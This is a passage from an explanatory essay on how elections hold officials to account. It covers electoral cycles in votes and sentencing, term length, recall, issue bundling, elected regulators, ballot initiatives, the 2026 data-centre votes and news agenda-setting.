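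Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers’ Horizon and Trade Reforms*, studied 29 votes that Congress held between 1973 and 2005 on bills to free trade. Senators in the last two years of their terms were about 8 percentage points less likely to vote for freer trade than those in the first two, when average support was about 84%. (The paper gives 10 percentage points, but that figure is the 8 points divided by the 84%.) Differences between the senators facing election at different times could have caused the gap, so they also compared each senator's own votes over the years and found a drop of about 9 points. Hillary Clinton voted on six of these bills in her first term as senator for New York. She supported the four in the first four years and opposed the two in the last two.

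Fear of losing seems to explain the pattern. Members of the House, who are always within two years of an election, voted much like senators in the last two years of their terms. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats showed no clear shift. Very safe seats made up only about 5% of the observations, so the test could easily have missed a modest change there. Two of the votes came in December, after an election but before the winners took their seats, and none of the senators who had just lost voted against the bills.

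So elections do influence senators' decisions, but on trade the influence is strongest in the last third of the term. Whether the shift was for the better depends on one's view of trade. Most Americans told pollsters that they opposed freer trade, so the shift brought senators closer to public opinion as the election approached. Most economists think the public was wrong and would call the shift pandering. Elections restrain officials from doing what voters dislike, which includes theft but also sound policies whose benefits have not yet appeared.

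Judges are a harder case, because they are supposed to decide by the law and the facts. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) examined 22,095 sentences that Pennsylvania judges passed in the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. These judges serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. Even so, a judge about to face the vote gave sentences three to four months longer than one who had just won, after adjusting for the crime, the sentencing guidelines and the defendant's record. The median sentence was about a year, so the increase was 24 to 37%. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to the approach of elections.

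They argue that voters know almost nothing about judges and usually hear of one only when something goes wrong. The news covers a convict who leaves prison early and robs someone, but not one who serves two years more than he deserved, since nearly all prisoners say their sentences are too long. A judge who wants to keep her post therefore has a reason to err on the side of harshness, especially as the vote approaches. Even the judges with the harshest records became somewhat harsher as their elections neared. A defendant sentenced shortly before an election may therefore spend extra time in prison, which no later election can give back.

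The effect varies by state. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states and applied the same analysis to severe crimes in each. They confirmed the pattern in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three states in their data that earlier researchers had studied. They found no such pattern in Georgia, Kentucky or Minnesota, and the results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive. The tenth state, Virginia, appoints its judges. The pattern was stronger where judicial elections attracted more challengers and campaign donors. Ten states are too few to establish the cause, but the finding fits the deterrence condition. Where nobody runs against a judge, p is close to zero throughout her term, and she has no reason to change her sentencing as the vote approaches.

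### The case for long terms

If officials behave differently when an election is near, annual elections could influence them throughout their terms. They would also shorten the delay between a decision and the next vote, leaving voters less to forget. The framers of the American constitution accepted only part of this argument. As Titiunik recounts, they thought short terms would keep representatives dependent on the people and protect the people from leaders who went bad. They also feared that representatives who always had an election coming up would avoid unpopular but necessary measures, neglect anything slow to show results, and never learn the job. *The Federalist 71* defends a four-year presidency partly on the ground that it gives a president time to persuade the public to accept a measure it dislikes at first.

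Argentina has twice assigned legislators' term lengths by lottery, creating something close to an experiment. When democracy returned in 1983, the country elected its whole lower house at once. To restart the normal rotation, a public lottery gave half the members two-year terms and half four-year terms. In 2001 the country elected its whole Senate at once, and another lottery gave senators terms of two, four or six years. In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) compared how hard legislators with different term lengths worked in their first two years.

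Argentine legislators with longer terms did more. J-PAL's research summary *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* reports that they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the Senate on a combined index of attendance, bills and similar measures. Lower-house members with four-year terms attended 6.3 percentage points more committee meetings, from a base of 51%, and got almost twice as many bills passed.

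The evidence suggests that campaigning doesn't explain why members with short terms worked less. Senators with six years ahead of them worked harder than those with four, at a time when neither group had an election to fight. The effect was also larger for members in competitive seats, whose time in office depended most on the length of the term. Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that legislators put more into work when they expect to be there to enjoy the results. Someone who may be gone in two years has little reason to work on a bill that takes three to show benefits.

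This result counts against the models of Barro and Ferejohn, which imply that officials serve the public better when they face the voters sooner. Dal Bó and Rossi make this point in *Term Length and Political Performance*, an earlier version of the study. But the lottery provides evidence on work such as attending committees, not on whether members with longer terms stole more or listened less to voters. Argentines also vote for party lists, not individual legislators. A member who wants to return has to please the party leaders who draw up the list, so the study may be better evidence about job security than about control by voters.

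Titiunik's American evidence answers part of that objection. After redrawing their districts, Arkansas, Illinois and Texas randomly assign state senators to two-year or four-year terms, and these senators run under their own names. In the three states combined, senators with two-year terms abstained more often, introduced fewer bills, and raised and spent more money on campaigns. They did not vote noticeably closer to what their districts wanted, which is where the supposed benefit of frequent elections should have been easiest to see. The results varied between states, however, and giving some senators longer terms may not have the same effect as giving them to everyone.

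The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Late in their terms, senators and judges adjust particular decisions that they think voters will notice. Voters don't see most legislative work at any point in the term, so an earlier election does little to encourage it, and a shorter stay in office makes it less worth doing. It is therefore reasonable to accept long terms in exchange for better work on slow problems, provided that something other than the vote guards against theft in the early years.

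### Recall and early elections

Recall elections are meant to keep long terms without making voters wait until the next scheduled election to punish an official. If enough citizens sign a petition, the official faces a vote mid-term. This raises δ in the deterrence condition because punishment could come within months, and raises p because voters judge the act while they still remember it. California's voters recalled Governor Gray Davis in 2003, less than a year after re-electing him, and voted to keep Governor Gavin Newsom in 2021.

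Recall works only if someone can organise and pay for a petition, which favours causes with money or an existing network. Opponents of an abuse that harms many people slightly are unlikely to have either. Recall can also make officials feel election-year pressure throughout their terms. In 2018 voters in Santa Clara County, California, recalled Judge Aaron Persky over a six-month jail sentence for sexual assault that many people thought far too light. Voters may have been right about that sentence, but if Huber and Gordon are right about how judges respond to voters, the campaign gave other judges a new reason to be harsh on every defendant, however far off their own elections were. Similarly, a governor whom a well-funded group can bring to a vote at any time is unlikely to close a popular but ruinous pension scheme.

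How early parliamentary elections affect the check on a government depends on who can call them. Where parliament can remove a government through a vote of no confidence, ministers can lose office within days of a scandal. The vote usually needs rebels from the governing party to pass, and they may lose their own seats in the election that follows. Where the prime minister chooses the date, an early election can weaken the check, because the government can hold one while the economy is growing and before voters feel the effects of a bad decision. This timing sometimes fails to help the government, as when Theresa May called a British election three years early in 2017, with a large lead in the polls, and lost her majority.

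None of these devices reverses a decision. A recall can come sooner than an ordinary election, but it still comes after the act.

### AI progress and the electoral calendar

When technology changes quickly, more happens between one election and the next. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. It also has a stricter measure that requires success 80% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time for the stricter measure at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also put the doubling time at roughly four months.

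At that rate, there would be six doublings in a two-year term, a factor of 64, and twelve in a four-year term, a factor of 4,096. If AI systems could do an hour's work when a legislature was elected, they could do a week and a half's work by the end of a two-year term and about two years' full-time work by the end of a four-year one.

These factors assume that a trend continues, which it may not, and they are very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would make the factors about 11 and 116. The most recent measurements are the least certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems have reached that level. METR also said that its June figures were not robust.

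A company whose AI system can work alone for a month still needs computers, money, customers and permission to operate. These take time to acquire and leave traces that officials can follow, so the length of the tasks a system can complete also doesn't measure the company's power.

Even at the slower rate, the AI systems that officials make decisions about in the middle of their term will be quite different from the ones candidates made promises about during the campaign. Voters cannot instruct officials on questions nobody has yet asked, so they have to rely more on choosing people of good judgement and less on punishing particular decisions. They still have some influence during the term. Americans vote in federal elections every two years, local elections fall in other years, and parties watch the polls constantly. If a government mishandles AI in its first year, voters may punish it in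 a midterm election, if they have noticed by then.

Voters are most likely to notice things that keep happening. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide claims, and it wrongly refuses thousands of people every month. The refusals continue into election year, so voters do not need long memories. Journalists also have more time to discover the fault. If they have a one-in-five chance of exposing it in any year, they have about a 59% chance over four years. A new government can then switch the system off and reopen the claims. Rare elections can therefore discipline decisions that officials repeat, the public can see, and a successor can reverse.

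Elections do much less to constrain a decision that an official makes once, early in a term and out of sight. If a government lets a company publish the full workings of a dangerous AI model, people around the world can copy the files within hours, and no later government can collect the copies. A secret order to hand a police force's surveillance to a private system may stay hidden until after the election. Some decisions prevent the next election from happening. A check on decisions like these has to come before they take effect, from a legislature that must give its consent or a court that can suspend the order while it hears the case.

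## Why one vote cannot judge many decisions

Voters who remember an abuse on election day still face the problem of bundling, because their one vote for each office has to cover everything the officeholder did. In one term, a governor may cut taxes, reform the schools and give a prison contract to a donor. A citizen who likes the first two decisions but hates the third cannot vote on them separately, so she has to decide which matter more to her.

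Bundling lowers p, the fall in an official's chance of re-election if he commits an abuse. Suppose the governor expects 54% of the vote, and 60% of voters, including 60% of his own supporters, dislike the prison contract. If one in ten of these supporters cares enough to switch sides, he loses about three points and still wins with just under 51%. In a separate vote on the contract, voters would reject it by 60 to 40. He wins because the contract has low salience, meaning that it has little influence on how people vote.

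A governor who understands this can plan for it. If his school reform has given him a comfortable lead, he knows roughly how many votes he can lose over the prison and still win.

### How most voters can lose on every issue

Bundling many issues into one vote can do more than soften a punishment, because it can also let a party win despite unpopular policies. Moisei Ostrogorski, in a 1902 study of British and American political parties, blamed much of what was wrong with them on mixing many issues in one contest. In 1976 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named a paradox after him. Lee Drutman uses it in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies* to explain recent American elections.

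Suppose parties X and Y take opposite positions on three issues, and each voter supports the party they agree with on more issues.

| Group | Share of voters | Prefers on issue 1 | Prefers on issue 2 | Prefers on issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| B | 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| C | 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| D | 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |

Party X wins with 60% of the vote. But on issue 1, groups C and D, who together make up 60% of voters, prefer party Y's position. The same is true of groups B and D on issue 2, and of A and D on issue 3. The winner can therefore enact three policies that most voters oppose, even though everyone is well informed and votes sensibly.

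The result can be more lopsided if voters care about some issues much more than others. Suppose groups A, B and C each agree with party X on only one issue, different for each group, and care about nothing else. Party X again wins with 60%, although on each issue 80% of voters now oppose it. A party can therefore build a majority by promising several small groups the one thing each wants most.

These electorates are invented, and real ones may rarely fit the pattern so exactly. Drutman looked for it in American survey data from before the 2024 election, using four issues: abortion, health care, immigration, and whether the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 was an insurrection. The Democratic position was more popular on each. About 27% of respondents agreed with the Democrats on all four and 15% with the Republicans on all four, but the presidential race was close. Respondents who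 sided with the Republicans on three of the four issues favoured Donald Trump by 70% to 4%, while those who sided with the Democrats on three favoured Joe Biden by only 54% to 21%.

Drutman concludes that voters who disagree with both parties on something give more weight to the issues on which they agree with Republicans. He may be right, but the four issues leave out inflation and taxes, and some respondents may simply have been loyal to a party. By his count, the Democrats still had a majority when he combined the issues, but it was much smaller than on most of the issues separately. In his data, bundling shrinks a majority but doesn't produce the full paradox.

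He would like more parties, because with six parties voters could choose among six bundles. This should help voters express what they want, but it helps them less in punishing a government. Several parties usually have to form a coalition after the vote, and each can blame its partners for whatever went wrong.

### Why competition between parties may not help

Competition between parties may not solve this problem, because a party can sometimes win by giving up a popular position. In the table above, party Y offers the popular position on all three issues and loses. If Y adopts X's unpopular position on issue 1, the parties differ only on issues 2 and 3. Group D still prefers Y and group C still prefers X, while groups A and B each agree with X on one of those issues and with Y on the other. If the voters in A and B split evenly between the parties, Y wins by 60 to 40.

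*Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) gives three reasons why electoral competition may not bring policy on a particular issue into line with what the majority wants. All three depend on issues being bundled into one vote. The paper's technical appendix sets out the mathematics for a case with two parties that disagree about public spending and a regulation that most citizens favour, such as a cap on what an industry may charge.

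One reason is that party members choose candidates who share their own views. If one party's members oppose the cap, the majority that wants it will get it only if the other party wins, and which party wins depends mostly on spending.

Another is that a minority may care about the cap far more than the majority does. If shareholders and workers in the industry will desert any candidate who supports the cap, while most of its supporters still vote on spending, a party that backs it will lose the minority's votes and gain few from the majority. Both parties therefore nominate opponents of the cap, and the majority has no candidate who supports it.

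The remaining reason is money. An interest group may contribute to the campaigns of candidates who oppose the cap, and the advertising this pays for wins over voters with weaker views. If the contributions bring in more votes than supporting the cap would, both parties again nominate opponents of the cap. In Besley and Coate's model, the majority has no chance of getting its regulation in this case or the previous one, even though the parties compete fairly for every vote.

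Voters who would change their vote over an issue have far more influence than voters who merely have an opinion on it. John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) found evidence for this in *How Elections Matter*, a study of environmental policy in American states from 1960 to 2000. Few people choose a governor mainly for his environmental policy, but in their model, a governor who wants another term may adjust it to attract the minority who do. They compared governors who could run again with those barred by term limits, and found that the prospect of re-election strongly affected environmental policy.

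A committed minority can thus hold an official to account on an issue that most voters ignore. This helps when the minority is watching for an abuse that would harm everyone, as voters worried about police surveillance might be, but it does harm when the minority profits from the abuse.

### Regulators on the ballot

If bundling weakens voters' control, letting them vote on an issue separately should strengthen it. American states offer a test because each has a commission that regulates electricity prices. In most states the governor or another politician appoints the commissioners, but in some the voters elect them. Fourteen states elected theirs in 1960 and eleven in 1997.

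Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* that few people choose a governor for his views on electricity prices. He can therefore appoint commissioners who are friendly to the electricity companies and keep almost all his votes, even though many of his voters pay electricity bills. A candidate for an elected commission has nothing else to campaign on, so she has a strong reason to promise lower bills.

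*Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, an earlier overview by Besley (2002), describes the test he and Coate ran using electricity prices from 1960 to 1997 in states that kept the same method of choosing regulators throughout. After adjusting for production costs and other differences between states, they estimated that households in states with elected regulators paid around $60 a year less for electricity, in 1992 dollars. Elected regulators were also less likely to let companies pass rising costs on to customers. Other researchers found that electricity companies had lower bond ratings in states that elected regulators, as one would expect if regulators were holding down their profits.

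Older studies had mostly found no difference, and a 1984 review concluded that the method of selection probably mattered little to the average customer. Many of the older studies compared states at a single point in time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of electing regulators from other differences between those states. Besley and Coate's estimate is more convincing because it uses data from many years, but this does not fully remove the problem. Only six states changed their method in almost four decades, and states where consumers have more political influence may be more likely both to elect regulators and to hold prices down.

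Low electricity prices also have a drawback that customers may not notice until later. A company can't move a power station once it has built it, so a regulator can win votes by holding prices down, which leaves the company with little reason to build another. Besley reports that states with elected regulators had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, which suggests, though it does not prove, that companies there invested less. Voters seem to have got the low prices they could see on a monthly bill, but less of the investment that didn't appear there.

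A more recent example comes from Georgia, where voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission. In November 2025, after repeated increases in electricity bills, two Democrats defeated two Republican commissioners with more than 60% of the vote each. No Democrat had won a statewide election for a state office there since 2006. The campaign was largely about bills and who should pay for the power that data centres use.

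Georgia had elected its commissioners for generations, and Republicans had kept winning. In most years the commission races were far down a ballot that also listed candidates for president or governor, and many voters probably just followed party labels. In 2025 they were the only statewide contests, because a voting rights lawsuit had delayed them. This suggests that giving an issue its own elected office may not be enough for voters to judge it separately if they fill that office on the same day, and by the same party labels, as all the others. But turnout was much lower than in a governor's race, Atlanta held city elections that day, and Democrats did well in other states, so electricity bills may not explain the whole margin.

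The losing commissioners stayed in office until the end of the year. In December, before the winners took their seats, the commission voted unanimously to let the state's largest electricity company increase its generating capacity by about half, mostly to supply data centres. Voters had judged the commissioners on the right issue, but this decision, which will affect bills for decades, came after the election.

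### Electing more of the executive

In *The Unbundled Executive* (2008), the political scientist Christopher Berry and the law professor Jacob Gersen apply the same idea to much larger offices. They imagine Americans directly electing a war executive, an education executive or an agriculture executive, each with sole authority over one field that now belongs to the president. They put the chance of the United States adopting this at approximately zero, but they think it would make the government more accountable to voters than it is under a single president. They note that most states already elect an attorney general and some other executives separately from the governor.

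Their argument starts with an executive who controls several areas of policy. In each area, most voters want one policy and an interest group wants another, and the group will reward the executive with campaign money or a bribe if it gets its way. The executive can side with the interest groups in some areas and keep voters happy with the rest. An executive who controls only the water supply has nothing else to offer voters if she sides with the interest group. If each area had its own elected executive, voters could also choose people for particular skills, picking a good wartime leader without having to accept his views on farming.

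In the deterrence condition, dividing an office raises p but also lowers V, because a smaller office is worth less to keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that being president is worth 100 and an abuse in one field would lower his chance of re-election by 3 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.8, the vote deters abuses worth up to 2.4 to him. If a separate official holds only that field, her post might be worth 33, but the same abuse might lower her chance of re-election by 30 points, which raises the limit to about 7.9. If V fell by a larger factor than p rose, dividing the office would weaken deterrence. Dividing power also limits what any one official can steal or order, which the calculation leaves out.

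An official appointed by the president would not achieve the same thing, even if she specialised in one field. Berry and Gersen give the example of a president who appoints an environment chief. Voters can punish him for a bad choice, but they have to judge it along with everything else in the bundle, so he can make some bad appointments and keep their support as long as most of his other policies are popular.

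Electing many officials separately has costs. Voters would have to work out who holds each post and which services that person is responsible for. American local ballots often list two dozen or more offices, usually without identifying the incumbents, and around three-quarters of local elections don't show candidates' parties. If voters stop paying attention, an official in an obscure post can serve an interest group at little risk. Separate officials may also obstruct each other, for example when one approves a housing estate and another refuses to build its road.

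Some American governments seem to be well within the range where this matters. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's *Unified versus Divided Political Authority* cites a 1992 count in which New Jersey elected one state executive official, its governor, while Pennsylvania elected 1,200. It also cites Berry and Gersen's finding that local governments with more separately elected authorities tend to be larger. Each authority draws on the same taxpayers and has little reason to consider what the others are spending.

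Blurred responsibility is a more serious problem for anyone worried about concentrated power. In *The Federalist 70*, Alexander Hamilton defended having one president partly because it gave the public "a single object for the jealousy and watchfulness of the people". If five executives share responsibility for a failed war, each can blame the other four. Berry and Gersen answer that each executive should have exclusive authority over one field. This works better for maintaining water pipes than for fighting a war, which also involves the treasury, the diplomats and the intelligence agencies.

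### When voters are better off with one official

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita model a government with two tasks, such as running schools and policing. Voters can elect one official to do both or a separate official for each. The question of which to choose would arise even if nobody were corrupt and officials never got in each other's way. Politicians differ in how good they are at each task, and nobody knows how good a politician is until he or she has done the job. Voters see how each task turned out, which depends on the official's skill, effort and luck.

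When one official runs both the schools and the police, voters have more evidence about her. If officials who manage schools well usually manage police well too, good schools are evidence that she is also good at managing police. When a different official runs each, voters have less evidence about either one, but they can keep a good school manager and dismiss a bad police manager.

The number of officials also affects how hard they work. A single official makes more effort in total than two would, because good work on either task helps her keep the whole job. In their model, she makes about 41% more effort than two officials combined if the two tasks matter equally, skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other, and the total rewards of office stay the same. But she may divide that effort badly. Voters who care mostly about schools want most of the effort to go there, and two separate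 officials can come closer to that balance.

The best arrangement depends partly on how much politicians differ in ability. When they are about equally able, it matters little whom voters choose, so the best arrangement is the one that gives officials better incentives. When they differ enormously, choosing well matters most, and separate offices are better because voters can dismiss a bad official without losing a good one.

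This usefully corrects the idea that dividing an office always gives voters more control, but it applies more to competence than to abuse. The officials in the model choose only how hard to work, and no interest group offers them anything. Berry and Gersen had in mind a president whom voters forgive for a corrupt contract because the economy is good, and the model doesn't include that case. It seems sensible to elect a separate official where a field is easy to define, voters notice the results, and somebody stands to gain a lot from capturing it. Electricity prices fit that description well, and so does the office of an attorney general who may have to investigate the governor.

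### Letting voters decide the issue itself

Voters can also decide one issue themselves and leave the rest of the bundle to officials. In about half of American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, a procedure called the initiative. Progressive reformers promoted it in the early twentieth century because they thought special interests controlled state legislatures.

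In Besley and Coate's model, initiatives give the majority a chance of getting its way on an issue where it previously had none. They can work even without a vote. If the majority is large enough, everyone can foresee that an initiative would pass, so both parties may nominate candidates who support the popular regulation, and nobody needs to propose one. An election can likewise restrain an official years before it happens, but the threat of an initiative applies to a single decision.

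An interest group can still fight the initiative. The economist John Matsusaka notes that critics have feared wealthy groups would have an advantage, because they can pay people to collect signatures, buy more advertising, and spend more on getting their supporters to the polls. Legislatures may also limit a procedure that lets voters bypass them. Matsusaka (2023) found that between 1960 and 2022, state legislatures proposed about four constitutional or legal changes that would restrict initiatives and referendums for every one that would expand them.

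Even if nobody manipulates the process, voting on each issue separately can leave most voters on the losing side of most issues, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976. If the electorate in the table above votes on the three issues separately, Y's position wins each vote by 60 to 40. Group D gets everything it wants, but groups A, B and C, who make up 60% of voters, each lose on two of the three issues.

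So the same people, with the same opinions, can feel cheated either way. If they elect party X, a majority opposes every policy, whereas if they vote issue by issue, a majority supports every policy but most voters lose on most issues. Separate votes give the average voter 1.8 of the three policies he wants, compared with 1.2 under party X. But that average treats all issues as equally important to everyone. If the voters in group A care a great deal about issue 1 and very little about the others, they may have good reason to want a party to bargain for them.

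Legislators often trade votes. A rural member supports a city's railway in return for a city member's vote on irrigation, and both districts may benefit. If legislators voted on each project separately, both could fail. Bundling is therefore useful in ordinary politics, where people want different things and can compromise. It is harder to defend when one item is an official's private gain, since nobody outside his circle benefits from including it.

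### The data-centre votes of November 2026

In the American midterm elections of 2026, many voters could express a view on the same issue through both kinds of vote on one day. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI systems, had become widely unpopular. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor.

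Many opponents of data centres still supported candidates from the party more closely associated with building them. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Because of bundling, these voters had to either protest about data centres by supporting a party they disagreed with on much else, or stay with their own party and accept its record on them. Voters make a similar choice when they forgive a candidate of their own party for undemocratic conduct.

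The issue probably cost Republicans some votes. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (2026) polled 1,000 American adults in August and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Among opponents, 48% intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But some of them may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates did, so the poll cannot show how many votes the issue changed.

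In Texas, the threat of defeat changed what the governor said well before election day. In 2025, Greg Abbott had promised that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some, and Texas then shut down the automatic system that was issuing them. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had told voters that the pause existed in name only and promised a moratorium on construction.

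It is hard to know how much data centres contributed to Abbott's defeat. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but doubted he would have won, given the margin. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, said the election was a referendum on President Trump and the economy. Both men work for groups with a stake in how politicians read the result, and a vote for governor can't settle their disagreement. A new governor can claim that voters endorsed any part of her programme, and a defeated one can attribute his loss to whichever part of his record he is most willing to defend.

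Voters' views were much clearer in the separate ballot measures. Nazzaro and Frazin count 41 local measures to restrict data centres and report that voters favoured restriction in all but one. A Republican who wanted to stop a data centre and keep a Republican senator could vote for the restriction and for the senator. Besley and Coate's argument predicts this difference, because the measures let voters act on an opinion that too few of them would have switched parties over.

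The count needs some care because it comes from press reports rather than a list of certified results. Talking Points Memo gives the same total of 40 out of 41, but its examples include a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, which is not a data centre measure, and a moratorium in Maine that lasts only 180 days. It also mentions "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio" without saying whether this covered the state or one locality. This probably refers to bans in some Ohio communities, since Nazzaro and Frazin place 21 of the local measures in Ohio, and those votes would make little sense if the whole state were imposing a ban. Campaigners also tend to propose measures where they expect to win, so the count is weaker evidence about the average town than the exit polls are. Even if a few of the measures belong in a different category, local voters rejected data centres far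 more consistently than they rejected Republicans.

Deciding the issue town by town has a drawback that Berry and Gersen would recognise. Each town's residents can refuse a data centre and still use AI services that run elsewhere. If every town refuses, the result is a national policy on computing that no voter had the chance to consider as a whole. CBS News polling earlier in the year found that more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, so some towns may later reverse their decisions.

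The measures also did not limit most of the AI companies' power. A vote on a building site does not decide who controls the AI models, what the company trains them to do, which governments may use them, or whether outsiders may test them. A company that loses in one town can apply in the next, rent computers from another firm or build abroad. If enough places refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow all the companies. The scarcity might also help companies that already have data centres, because later rivals would find it harder to build their own.

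Voters could influence those other decisions more directly by electing an AI regulator, as Georgians elect the regulators of their electricity company. But elected utility regulators seem to have favoured low bills, which may have reduced investment. An elected AI regulator might likewise win votes more easily by cutting the price of a popular assistant than by insisting on safety tests, because voters wouldn't notice the harms those tests prevented. A state regulator's authority would also end at the state line, while the company could run the same model elsewhere.

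## How the choice of news decides what voters judge

Voters judge all of a government's decisions with a single vote, so each voter has to decide which ones matter most. Voters learn nearly all they know about these decisions from the news, which has room for only a few of them. Editors choose what to report, how prominently and for how long, and these choices influence which decisions voters have in mind on election day.

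If nobody reports an abuse, then p, the fall in the official's chance of re-election, is zero, even if every voter would have objected.

### Agenda-setting, persuasion, priming and framing

Agenda-setting is researchers' term for influence over which matters people think about. It differs from persuasion, which changes what people think of a matter. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In the case of the governor who gave a donor a prison contract that 60% of voters disliked, a columnist could persuade some of those voters that the contract saves money. An editor who keeps the contract on the front page for a week may change nobody's opinion of it, but more readers will be thinking about it when they vote.

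Priming changes the standard by which people judge an official. After a week of front pages about the contract, a voter who used to judge the governor by his record on schools may judge him by his honesty. Framing changes how people understand an issue by changing how the news describes it. News reports can describe the same contract as a favour to a donor or as a way to relieve crowded prisons. The line between framing and agenda-setting is blurry. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how researchers first studied which issues get attention and later studied which aspects of an issue do.

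Agenda-setting is harder to object to than slanted reporting, because an editor can do it without printing anything false or one-sided. Even if every story in a newspaper is accurate, voters may judge the governor only on the state's schools because no reporter looked into its prisons.

### From a correlation to experiments

The first real test came during the 1968 presidential election, when McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying, and compared the answers with coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and network newscasts that supplied almost all the town's political news. The correlation between the prominence of issues in the main stories and their importance to voters was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect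 match.

That figure rests on only about five issues, and it doesn't show what caused what. Editors may have been following their readers' interests, or both may have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that they had not proved agenda-setting, but they thought it more plausible than the alternatives, because none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill and few voters saw anything of the campaign except through the media. The second reason works well for campaign speeches but less well for the Vietnam War, which many families knew about because a son was fighting in it. In a later overview, McCombs reported that the vast majority of such comparisons give correlations of 0.5 or better, but these correlations don't establish causation either.

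Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested how news coverage affects voters' judgments by altering newscasts. In experiments reported in *News That Matters* (1987), local residents watched what they believed were ordinary network newscasts over several days. The researchers had inserted old stories, so that one group saw several reports on weaknesses in American defences and another saw none. Afterwards, viewers who had seen the defence stories ranked defence as a more important problem than before. The researchers had assigned viewers to the groups at random, so neither outside events nor the viewers' own interests could explain the difference. These viewers also gave more weight to President Carter's handling of defence when they rated his overall performance, an effect called priming. Both effects may be weaker at home, where people can change the channel and see many other stories.

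In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) report an experiment with real news. They spent almost five years recruiting 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. Each time, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject in a broad area such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, then randomly chose which week the articles would appear.

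Over 35 rounds, about three extra articles raised the number of Twitter posts on the whole policy area by 19% on the first day. Over the week, they added about 13,000 posts, or about 10% of a normal week's total. The effect was gone by the sixth day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

This is a large effect for a few small outlets, though the researchers tended to choose quiet weeks, when the articles had little competition. They measured what people posted, not what they thought important or how they voted. Together with Iyengar and Kinder's results, the study is good evidence that coverage causes attention, and it suggests that attention soon fades if coverage stops.

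### Officials whom newspapers rarely cover

If coverage raises p, officials who expect more coverage should behave differently. Comparing well-covered politicians with obscure ones would be misleading, because hard-working politicians give reporters more to write about. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) avoids this problem by looking at where people buy newspapers. A newspaper writes more about a member of Congress if more of its readers live in that member's district. Newspaper markets grow up around cities, while district boundaries depend on population counts and political bargaining, so markets and districts match closely in some places and poorly in others.

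They call this fit congruence, and for each area they calculate it as

congruence = sum over all newspapers of (paper's share of local sales × share of its readers who live in the district).

Suppose two papers sell equally well in a county, and one has 90% of its readers in the district while the other has 10%. Congruence is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. In Snyder and Strömberg's example from north-western Missouri, the St. Joseph News-Press had 93% of its readers in one congressional district, but people in the south of that district read the Kansas City Star, which had only 18% of its readers there. Voters in the same district could therefore expect very different amounts of news about their representative.

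Where the fit was better, voters were more likely to remember their representative's name. Representatives from well-covered districts more often testified at congressional hearings and voted against their own party, and their areas received more federal money. This suggests that coverage makes representatives work harder for their constituents. That is not always good for the country, since other districts help pay for what one district gains.

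In *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, Myers (2025) applied the method to American state legislators from 2000 to 2022. In his survey data, only 10% of people could name their state legislator. A one-standard-deviation increase in congruence raised that share by about 3 percentage points, cut the share of votes that legislators missed from 3.3% to about 3%, and led them to sponsor about two more bills. The gap between how narrowly elected Democrats and Republicans voted shrank by about 5%. People in districts with higher congruence were no better informed about which party controlled the legislature or Congress, so a general interest in politics probably doesn't explain the results.

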